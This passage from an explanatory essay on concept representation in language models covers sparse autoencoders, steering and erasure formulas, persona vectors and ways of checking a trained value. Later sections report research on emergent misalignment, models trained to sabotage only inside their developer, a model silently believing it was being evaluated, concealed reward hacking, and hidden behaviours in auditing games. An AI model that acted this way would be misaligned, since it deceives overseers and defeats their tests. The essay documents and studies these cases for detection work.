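The baseline with limited movement is only partly random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so the part learned from data can be up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. Even so, a dictionary can clearly score well on these tests without finding the network's own directions.

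The causal result weakens a common defence of SAEs, that changing a feature changes what the model does. Tests that change a feature show that the network uses what the feature adds to an activation, but they don't test the feature's border, which depends on the encoder. Gemma treated "short" as starting with S, but the SAE's main feature for S didn't activate on it. The causal test confirmed that the information mattered and showed that the feature's border was in the wrong place.

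Bad results don't refute the sets picture either, because SAEs also fail on data built to fit it. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some properties were much rarer than others, four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%. In a larger artificial test, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the best SAE features identified known properties with an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes. An SAE might therefore draw many borders wrongly even if the network stores overlapping properties as neat directions.

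### Nested dictionaries

The best features in that test came from Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. Their training penalises the reconstruction error of the full dictionary and also of several smaller ones inside it, each consisting of the first $m$ features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|h - \hat{h}_m\|^2 + \text{penalties}$$

Here $\hat{h}_m$ is the activation rebuilt from the first $m$ features alone, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. The smallest dictionary must rebuild the activation without the remaining features, so it tends to learn common, general concepts. It may have no room for a "short" feature, and then "starts with S" has to be active on "short" too. This should reduce absorption, though absorption can still occur between features of the same level. The nested SAEs identified properties better than the other designs despite worse reconstruction,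 and this held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the hierarchy in their data.

*Tree SAE* (2026) trains a dictionary to learn a hierarchy of features, and measures absorption and splitting with the same first-letter task. Such dictionaries may describe nested concepts better, but researchers can't cite the nesting as evidence about the network, because they built it into the training.

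It is hard to tell whether such designs work better on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Two of its measures, which check whether removing features affects one concept and leaves others alone, could get worse as an SAE trained. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only 7 of 34 measures could reliably tell them apart, and four of those just measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each of three training runs. The audit didn't cover the absorption measure, so it has no bearing on the first-letter results.

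### Features that nobody can name

A category may be real even if its boundary looks wrong to us. The forum post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* uses the example of tarouf, a Persian code of politeness that takes many English words to explain. A feature for tarouf might look to an English speaker like a mixture of several concepts. Nick Cammarata gives a similar account of the neuron that responds to cats and cars, in which the unifying concept is a shape.

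There are less interesting explanations for apparent mixtures. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated things simply because the network's directions don't line up with its neurons. SAEs are meant to correct for this, but *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) notes that many descriptions of their features still cover several concepts. (Its PRISM is a method for describing features, unrelated to the prototype language model.)

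Any list of inputs could be called a concept that nobody has named, so such a claim needs a test. If cats and cars activate a neuron because of a shared shape, other objects with that shape should activate it too, and cats and cars drawn without it should not. The proposal that the neuron detects sleekness failed a similar test because the images that activated it most strongly included no snakes or ferrets, though it may still detect a more specific shape. For an SAE feature, finding the same odd grouping in dictionaries with different seeds and designs would also be evidence for an unnamed concept, since a grouping caused by absorption should change with the dictionary.

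### Conclusions that don't depend on the dictionary

Some of the case for overlapping sets doesn't depend on SAEs, including the counting objection to a single partition and the experiments with probes, swapped activations and linear maps. These provide good evidence that networks represent many properties at once and that some of those properties can be changed separately.

An inactive feature is weak evidence that a property is absent, since absorption or the choice of training seed could also explain the inactivity. Particular borders, failures to nest and competition between features are also weak evidence about the network until they reappear in a dictionary built on different assumptions. Reappearing under another seed isn't enough, because two ReLU SAEs trained with different seeds still share the assumption that borders are flat.

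Researchers can look for the network's boundaries directly by moving an activation in small steps and watching the later layers, as Gupta and colleagues did with weekdays. They could do the same across the point where an SAE feature becomes active. A ReLU feature adds almost nothing just past that point, so even a perfect ReLU SAE predicts no jump in the output there. A JumpReLU feature goes straight from zero to its threshold value, so the output should jump too if the network has a boundary at the same point. If the output changes smoothly there, the dictionary introduced the boundary.

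## Editing a learned value under each picture

An engineer who finds that a model flatters its users may want to change this without training a new model. The right edit depends on how the model represents flattery. If flattery is an overlapping set with its own direction, the engineer should add that direction to the model's activations or subtract it from them. If it is a cell in a partition or a graded prototype, the engineer should move activations towards a centroid or another landmark. If it lies on a continuous surface, the edit should follow that surface.

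### The arithmetic of an edit

The additive edit is the usual steering formula:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A landmark edit moves the activation a fraction $t$ of the way to a point $p$:

$$h' = (1-t)\,h + t\,p$$

A surface edit replaces the point for the current value $m$ with the point for a new value $m'$, and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

$$h' = h - f(m) + f(m')$$

Suppose an activation is at (1, 1), the landmark is at (4, 0) and the direction is (1, 0). For the surface edit, suppose also that intermediate values lie on the circle centred at (2, −1) that passes through the activation and the landmark.

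| Edit | Result | Distance from landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 | (4, 1) | 1 |
| Add 10 | (11, 1) | 7.1 |
| Interpolate halfway | (2.5, 0.5) | 1.6 |
| Interpolate fully | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Travel halfway along the circle | (2.7, 1.1) | 1.7 |

Adding 3 to the first coordinate matches the landmark's and leaves the second coordinate unchanged, but adding 10 overshoots. Interpolation can't overshoot while $t$ is at most 1, but a full step erases the original second coordinate, which may have recorded something unrelated, such as the language of the text. Interpolating halfway also puts the activation inside the circle, where it may not correspond to any intermediate value. Steering in small steps between neighbouring centroids, as Bhalla and colleagues did in Llama, stays closer to the curve.

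A fourth edit combines the first two. It sets the position along one direction to a target $s$ and changes nothing else. If $v$ has length 1, the formula is

$$h' = h + (s - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

With $s = 4$, both (1, 1) and (11, 1) move to (4, 1). Clamping an SAE feature works similarly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set one feature's activity to $\alpha$, rebuild the activation and add back the SAE's original reconstruction error. The other terms cancel, so the procedure adds $(\alpha - f_i)\,d_i$ to the original activation, where $f_i$ is the feature's current activity and $d_i$ is its decoder direction.

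Overshooting matters less in a transformer than the table suggests, because each layer rescales an activation before using it. When rescaled to length 1, the landmark is (1, 0), the result of adding 3 is about (0.97, 0.24) and the result of adding 10 is about (1.00, 0.09), so the larger push lands nearer the landmark. But it also shrinks the second coordinate from 0.71 in the rescaled original to about 0.09. A strong additive edit can therefore overwrite unrelated information.

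### Why a peak isn't proof of a prototype

The prototype picture predicts that an effect will peak at the centre and weaken beyond it. But Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, showed that peaks also arise without any prototypes. In their simplified model, steering adds $\alpha g_j$ to the score of token $j$, so a token with initial probability $p_j$ ends up with

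$$p_j(\alpha) = \frac{p_j\, e^{\alpha g_j}}{\sum_k p_k\, e^{\alpha g_k}}.$$

Suppose we steer towards sadness. The token "sad" starts at 9% with $g = 1$, "miserable" starts at 1% with $g = 2$, and all other tokens share 90% with $g = 0$. At a strength of 2, "sad" rises to 32%, but at 5 it falls to 6% because "miserable" now has most of the probability. Their combined probability rises from 10% to 57% and then to more than 99%. Each token's score changes at a constant rate, so the peak in the probability of "sad" comes entirely from competition between tokens.

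The theory predicts this S-shaped rise for the concept as a whole. It also predicts that the model's general performance gets worse with the square of the steering strength when the strength is near zero, so doubling a small strength does about four times the damage. For a real transformer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the strength grows without limit, the output stops depending on the prompt and depends only on the steering direction.

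They tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including evil, lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). At each strength, they sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, with some exceptions when punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down.

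This kind of saturation is compatible with a direction, and with a yes-or-no set whose threshold varies between prompts. It doesn't support a prototype whose membership fades beyond the centre. But rescaling removes much of the information about distance before it reaches later layers, so a prototype could produce the same curve if the network compares activations with it by angle.

### Steering benchmarks

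In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of controlling two versions of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. They gave the supervised methods 144 labelled examples per concept. A language model rated the steered responses from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

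The table also gives each method's detection score, which is the chance that the method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between centroids | 0.942 | 0.239 |
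| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. The earlier happy cat example suggests that this is because steering with the best probe for "cat" would also push against "happy".

With every steering method, responses became steadily less relevant to the instruction as the strength increased. The concept score rose and then fell in the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising in the later ones. The fall could mean that steering had overshot a landmark, or that early damage had spread through the remaining layers. The overall score is even less informative about prototypes, because it can fall while the concept gets stronger. For example, ratings of 1 for the concept and 1.5 for both relevance and fluency give an overall score of 1.29. If more steering raises the concept rating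 to 2 but lowers relevance to 0.5 and fluency to 1, the overall score falls to 0.86.

Jørgensen and Hansen argued that these results were unfair to SAEs because the features had poor labels. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to topic tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. SAE steering then came close to the LoRA score, though prompting still did better. However, they kept only the best matches and filtered for features likely to affect the output, so their scores come from a favourable selection of concepts.

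Steering with centroids from mixtures of factor analyzers also beat steering with SAE features in Shafran and colleagues' tests. None of these comparisons establishes how a model stores its concepts, because a better label or a better-trained direction can improve a score whichever picture is correct.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to control traits such as malice and sycophancy. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automated pipeline takes a plain-language description of a trait and produces responses with and without the trait. The vector is the difference between the two groups' centroids.

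This recipe produces a direction whether or not the model has a single direction for the trait. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found that quite different directions can have the same effect. They put 300 philosophical questions to Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. In each question the user stated an opinion, and they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched it. They derived one direction from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, and others from the model playing a sceptic, a judge or a devil's advocate, with no examples of sycophancy.

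On average, the three role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the purpose-built vector on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen. Yet they were nearly perpendicular to it, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. On Gemma, the small overlap pointed towards sycophancy, so it can't explain the reduction. Later layers might still convert both kinds of vector into the same internal change.

If sycophancy is a region, pushes in several directions could all take an activation out of it. Qwen's results fit that idea, but only trivially, because random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Gemma, random vectors did very little, and steering towards agreeable roles such as peacekeeper barely increased sycophancy. The effect of the critical roles grew as steering strength increased to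 the chosen value, but over the full range, including negative strengths, sycophancy did not consistently rise or fall.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a wider range of characters. They had three models play 275 roles and computed the direction from the average role to each model's default assistant character. The default lay almost at the end of the main axis of variation but nearer the middle of the others, so on the main axis it resembles one of Barsalou's ideals more than an average example.

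Pushing the models away from the default changed their behaviour in kind as well as in degree. With a moderate push, Qwen often claimed to be a person with a birthplace and years of experience. With an extreme push, Llama and Gemma became theatrical and mystical. A line that passes through several regions would produce such a sequence, but it isn't obvious that a single property growing along the line would. The extreme responses might also come partly from the models breaking down.

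### Edits that act only when needed

Lu and colleagues also tested an edit that leaves normal activations alone. Activation capping raises the position along the assistant direction to a minimum, $\tau$, if it has fallen below:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0)$$

With $\tau = 2$ and the direction (1, 0), capping moves (1, 1) to (2, 1) and leaves (11, 1) unchanged. On prompts that used invented personas to elicit harmful answers, it reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering performance on four tests of ability. Capping had to act on several layers at once, eight in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

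Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, applied similar edits to honesty and compassion. They used system prompts that told Llama 3.3 70B to conceal its mistakes or dismiss distressed users, then tried three edits to restore the missing trait. The first added a fixed vector to every activation. The other two changed only activations below a border that a linear classifier had learned. One moved the activation to a target near the honest or compassionate average, and the other reflected it across the border. If the border is at 2 and the target is at 4 along the first coordinate, the targeted edit moves (1, 1) to (4, 1), and the reflection moves it to (3, 1).

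All three edits restored much of the trait, with honesty scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores of about 71 to 78. The fixed vector damaged other abilities more, and small changes in its strength or layer spoiled the results. The conditional edits worked over a wider range of settings. These results favour treating a trait as having a normal range along its direction, but they can be explained without a central point in the whole space.

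The target edit for honesty lowered Llama's general abilities because activations from neutral text lay near the border or on its dishonest side. The partition had the same problem with plain water, which it had to classify as a vegetable. An activation unrelated to honesty still falls on one side of the border, and if that is the dishonest side, the edit changes it needlessly.

### Changing a value through training

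Persona vectors can also change what a model learns. In preventative steering, engineers add a trait's vector while they fine-tune the model and remove it afterwards. Suppose fitting the training data requires an activation of (4, 1), and the model's activation starts at (1, 1). If the engineers add 3 along the first coordinate, the model already fits the data, so training doesn't change the activation, and it returns to (1, 1) when they remove the vector. If they add only 2, training adds the remaining 1, and the activation is (2, 1) after they remove the vector.

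Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that protection grew less evenly with steering strength than this simple additive account predicts. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), which raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. Steering for hallucination left that trait above 96% at strengths up to 1.25, and between 70% and 95% at the maximum strength of 3. Sycophancy fell further, to 28% in Llama and to 60% and 76% in the two Qwen models. The slow start could reflect a threshold in the model, or just a scale that shows little change when traits are near 100%.

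The edit also affected untargeted behaviour. Steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 91% to 6% in the larger Qwen model. In Llama the rate fell from 61% to 14.5% at a steering strength of 2.25, then rose to 22% at 3. The reversal is weak evidence of a landmark because it comes from single training runs. Tang and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement may have come from undoing damage by the hallucination data, which seemed to weaken refusal on its own. Herbster and colleagues note that refusal also appears to span several dimensions.

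### Features behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's values by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change responsible. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad code or of bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find those that had become more active on 44 test questions.

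Steering tests picked out ten of the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. The strongest responded to speech by morally questionable characters, and the team called it the toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed malice in the fine-tuned models. Several others responded to sarcasm. The features caused different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts but did not increase false answers, while a sarcasm feature did. No single feature produced the same mixture of misbehaviour as any fine-tuned model. These results fit several overlapping properties better than one "misaligned" cell.

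Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach in four open models. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The best features in Llama and Qwen reached 25% and 16%, slightly or well below the highest rates from fine-tuning. Random features from the same pool almost never produced misaligned answers, so the effect depended on which feature the team steered.

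However, the features that caused the most misalignment weren't always the best at removing it. The strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to correct the fine-tuned models across all three training domains. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed often worked well. For example, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment in one Gemma 2 model from 27.5% to 1.3%. Under the sets picture, if misalignment has several sources, subtracting an inactive one should do little. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that, in small artificial worlds, one direction readily induced misalignment but only partly reversed it after training.

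The proportion of incorrect training data acts as another kind of strength. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples and found that the toxic persona feature became more active when 5% were incorrect. Misaligned answers appeared only at higher proportions, by 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A graded internal change therefore preceded the visible change in behaviour. The gap between the two could reflect a threshold in the network, but the grader also applied a threshold before counting an answer as misaligned.

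Vetter and colleagues likewise found that making a feature more active isn't always enough to cause misalignment. They retrieved web documents that activated the features they had identified, and fine-tuning on them made 21 of 23 features more active. But human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the team reformatted them as answers. Question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did, at rates of up to 10%.

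Further training can suppress emergent misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues reduced it to 0.1% with correct code and 0.5% with correct health advice, in 35 steps of four examples each. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on correct code, so this training had apparently suppressed the broad character without fully undoing the habit of writing insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in overlapping subspaces for training prompts and unrelated test prompts, which may be how narrow training has broad effects.

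However, a sudden jump or fast recovery may come from the data or the scoring rather than from a border inside the model. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), re-alignment at first seemed almost immediate, largely because the aligned and misaligned examples differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

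### What linear erasure removes

Engineers may want a model to stop using a property altogether, instead of having more or less of it. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method for this, whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $W$ rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the part of the rescaled activation that is correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result, which removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept.

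After the edit, no linear classifier can do better, on average, than one that ignores the activation and always makes the same prediction. "Better" means a lower value of any convex loss, including the one usually used to train classifiers. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when all the classes have the same centroid. Among all linear edits with an added constant that achieve this, the formula makes the smallest average squared change.

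*MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary steering to delete a direction is a special case that applies when the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. It also describes an edit that switches a concept by reversing the concept's correlation with the activations, rather than reducing it to zero as erasure does.

Activations can still carry a lot of information about a concept after their class centroids are made equal. Suppose honest answers have activations at (3, −1) and (3, 1), and dishonest ones at (1, −4) and (1, 4). LEACE sets every first coordinate to 2, which moves both centroids to (2, 0). The honest activations are then 1 unit from that point and the dishonest ones are 4 units away, so a rule based on distance still separates them perfectly. Even the linear rule "dishonest if the second coordinate is above 2" gets three out of four right,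 because LEACE's guarantee covers average loss, not the number of correct answers.

Linear erasure therefore suits a property that later layers read along a direction, but it can miss one they read as distance from a prototype. A deep network can also recover information that a linear classifier can't. To limit this, *LEACE* proposes erasing the concept at every layer in turn.

Erasing a concept over a whole dataset can also leave information about it within parts of the dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) addresses this by imposing the constraint separately within each group of tasks. Suppose honesty raises one coordinate by 1 in answers about code and lowers it by 1 in answers about medicine. If the two topics are equally common and otherwise alike, honest and dishonest answers have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing. A later layer that represents the topic could still recover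 honesty from that coordinate. Regions with their own local directions, as in a mixture of factor analyzers, could produce this pattern, and an engineer would then have to erase the concept separately in each region.

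## Checking a learned value under each picture

After engineers edit a value or train one into a model, they need to check that the model has the value they wanted and not a similar one. This is hard because similar values give the same results in clear cases, which are the easiest to write tests for. The other tests they need depend on how the model represents the value.

### Two versions of honesty

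Suppose a layer gives each statement two coordinates from 0 to 10. The first, $x$, is how far the statement departs from the facts, and the second, $y$, is how far it would mislead the listener. A plain truth is at (1, 1) and a plain lie is at (8, 8). A buyer asks whether a used car has been in any accidents. It crashed under its previous owner, but the seller answers, "I've never had a crash in it." This is true but misleading, so its coordinates are (1, 8).

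If honesty is a graded prototype, its centre might be at (0, 0), and the model might treat a statement as honest when its distance from the centre is less than 5. Let the distance be

$$\sqrt{x^2 + w\,y^2}$$

where $w$ sets how much it matters that the listener is misled. A literal version of honesty could have $w = 0.1$ and a broad version $w = 1$.

| Statement | Position | Distance, literal version | Distance, broad version |
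|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Plain lie | (8, 8) | 8.4 | 11.3 |
| Misleading truth | (1, 8) | 2.7 | 8.1 |

The two versions have the same prototype and classify plain truths and plain lies the same way, but only the literal version permits the seller's answer. Testing a model on more plain truths and lies won't show which version it has. A persona vector made from them won't either, because the difference between their average activations is the same under both versions.

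A checker has to establish the threshold along with the prototype and the distance measure. If we keep the broad version's distances but raise the threshold from 5 to 9, the seller's answer counts as honest again, while the plain lie remains dishonest.

If honesty is a cell in a partition, the checker has to find the cell's border, which depends on the neighbouring cells. Under the nearest-prototype rule, the seller's answer is 8.1 from the honest prototype and 7 from a dishonest prototype at (8, 8), so it counts as dishonest. If the dishonest prototype were at (10, 8), the same answer would be 9 from it and would count as honest, and someone who studied only the honest prototype would miss the change.

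If a network represents honesty as a yes-or-no set, the checker has to look for two kinds of mistake. The set may wrongly include misleading truths or exclude a false line spoken by a character in a story, which deceives nobody. Testing known honest statements can reveal only wrongful exclusions. Even a set that sorts every test statement correctly may match honesty poorly outside the test data. If the network instead represents honesty as a continuous surface, there might be no border to check, and the checker would have to compare the order and spacing of the values with the intended ones.

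### What 300 tests can show

Suppose a model fails a proportion $p$ of cases, and a checker draws $n$ independent cases at random. The probability that the model passes all of them is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests, this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

A model that fails at least 1% of the time has less than a one in twenty chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row, so 300 passes bound the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. After $n$ passes with no failures, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so getting it down to one in a million takes about three million tests. Three hundred rewordings of one question don't count as 300 tests, because their results aren't independent.

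The bound also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. If misleading truths make up 0.5% of the test cases, a sample of 300 contains none of them 22% of the time, and the literal version then gets a perfect score. If the engineers then use the model in a sales chatbot, where one case in ten might involve a misleading truth, it will fail 10% of the time. A checker who thought of misleading truths in advance would find the problem at once by testing 300 of them, but nobody can deliberately sample a kind of case they haven't thought of.

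Some models behave differently in the setting that matters. In 2026 Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. The models did this when used inside Anthropic but generally not elsewhere, so even a large sample from other users would reveal little. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that translates activations into text. When they used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. If that belief affects what a model does, its test results aren't a random sample of its ordinary behaviour.

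### What convexity would add

A checker who knew that the honest region was convex could draw conclusions about untested cases. Confirming two points would confirm everything on the line between them, and this extends to three points $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. Any weighted average of them, with positive weights that add up to 1, can be written as

$$\lambda_1 h_1 + \lambda_2 h_2 + \lambda_3 h_3 = (1-\lambda_3)\,\frac{\lambda_1 h_1 + \lambda_2 h_2}{1-\lambda_3} + \lambda_3 h_3.$$

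The fraction is a point on the line between $h_1$ and $h_2$, so it is in the region. The whole expression is on the line between that point and $h_3$, so it is in the region too. Repeating the argument for more points shows that the region contains the convex hull of the confirmed cases. For example, three tests at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) would confirm every statement in the triangle between them.

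Convexity also rules cases out. If a model classifies (1, 1) as honest and (1, 8) as dishonest, it must also classify (1, 10) as dishonest, because otherwise (1, 8) would lie between two honest points.

These conclusions require exact convexity, but measurements on real networks have found only approximate convexity. Even exact convexity would help very little in a space with thousands of dimensions, because new cases hardly ever fall between old ones. The convex hull of 300 activations spans at most 299 dimensions, so it has no volume in a space of 4,096. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is useless when there are more dimensions than observations.

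Adding more tests doesn't solve the problem. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull of the earlier ones unless their number exceeds about

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

For 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) attributes this to most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape being close to its surface. In $d$ dimensions, the outer 1% of a ball's radius contains $1 - 0.99^d$ of its volume, which is 95% for $d = 300$.

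Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect in an image classifier's activations. They chose some of the 512 dimensions at random and counted how many of 100,000 test images fell inside the hull of about a million training images. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test images did, but this fell to 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30. Convexity can't guarantee the classifier's answer for images outside the hull, but the classifier can still be right about them, and Balestriero and colleagues argue that falling outside the hull is no sign of poor performance.

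### Checking in fewer dimensions

Convexity is much more useful if later layers read honesty from only a few directions. Movement in any other direction then makes no difference, so the checker needs to cover only the few dimensions that matter. In one dimension, 300 confirmed cases are plenty. A new case drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls between the lowest and highest confirmed cases is

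$$1 - \frac{2}{301} \approx 99.3\%.$$

How hard the activations are to cover depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains them. Balestriero and colleagues showed that a one-dimensional curve can be as hard to cover as a high-dimensional cloud if it bends through many dimensions. They also found that adding unused dimensions around data in a flat four-dimensional space didn't reduce coverage. The curve that Claude uses to count characters mostly occupies six dimensions, so it is a more promising case than you would expect from the thousands of dimensions around it.

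However, the checker has to choose the right few dimensions. Someone who measured only departure from the facts would find the seller's answer between two plain truths and call it honest. The checker can justify leaving out the other coordinate only by showing that intervening on it doesn't change the model's behaviour. For the broad version, the behaviour would change.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

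A linear probe is a one-dimensional check. The best evidence about how well such checks generalise comes from probes for harmful requests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features would generalise better than a plain probe. They expected a few features with clear meanings to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Other prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as finding synonyms for its key words.

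The plain probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, meaning it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the plain probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. A plain probe also did worse on activations rebuilt by the SAE than on the originals, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

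SAEs did help the team clean the data. One feature separated the two classes well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* likewise found that SAE probes gave no consistent advantage, and that simpler methods could also find such accidental patterns. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model can tell that a question is answerable, and its results were more mixed. Plain probes did better on familiar data, but both methods varied widely on unfamiliar data.

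In an online exchange about the DeepMind results, Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that the results don't test whether SAEs find a model's concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that uses few concepts needn't generalise better than one that uses many. This is a fair defence of SAEs as descriptions of a network, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a prompt is harmful.

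A near-perfect AUC doesn't locate the boundary either, because it measures only the ranking. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on 450 prompts in which harmless requests use alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. On a separate set of benign prompts that sound harmful, the probes flagged 29% to 42% as unsafe. Like the two versions of honesty, "harmful" and "sounds harmful" agree on typical cases, and these probes had partly learned "sounds harmful".

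Tsatsos's main result is more encouraging. He applied the same probes, unchanged, to versions of the original models that developers had trained further. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the original prompt set changed by less than 0.03. So a checker may be able to keep a probe when the model changes, though the probe's errors will carry over too. Probes can also work on new tasks. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. According to Tsatsos, these probes worked in test environments they hadn't been trained on.

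A probe can fail because of how it combines scores across tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks, but 99% of attacks accompanied by very long stretches of code. For example, if 100 attack tokens score +5 each and 900,000 code tokens score −1 each, the average is −0.999. Taking the highest value of a moving average instead cut the misses to 2%, but the probe then wrongly flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. More elaborate probes balanced the two kinds of error better, but no method was best on every kind of data.

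### Audits for hidden behaviours

Probes work only for properties somebody has thought to look for. In an auditing game, researchers train an unwanted behaviour into a model and challenge others to identify it. In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams identified it. Marks later pointed out that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well, so the result is weaker evidence for interpretability tools than it first seemed.

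Testing one model can't show how well auditing works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and making up citations. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

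The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had another AI model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine activations helped with some models, but SAEs added little overall. Success also depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. The average success rate across tools was 51% for the easiest kind of model and 22% for the hardest.

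One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely found it through conversation, and none of the tools that examine activations helped. With a tool that made the models write the user's side of the conversation, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, because they invented users from Anthropic. The agent learned from this where to sample, which it would not have learned from 300 random tests.

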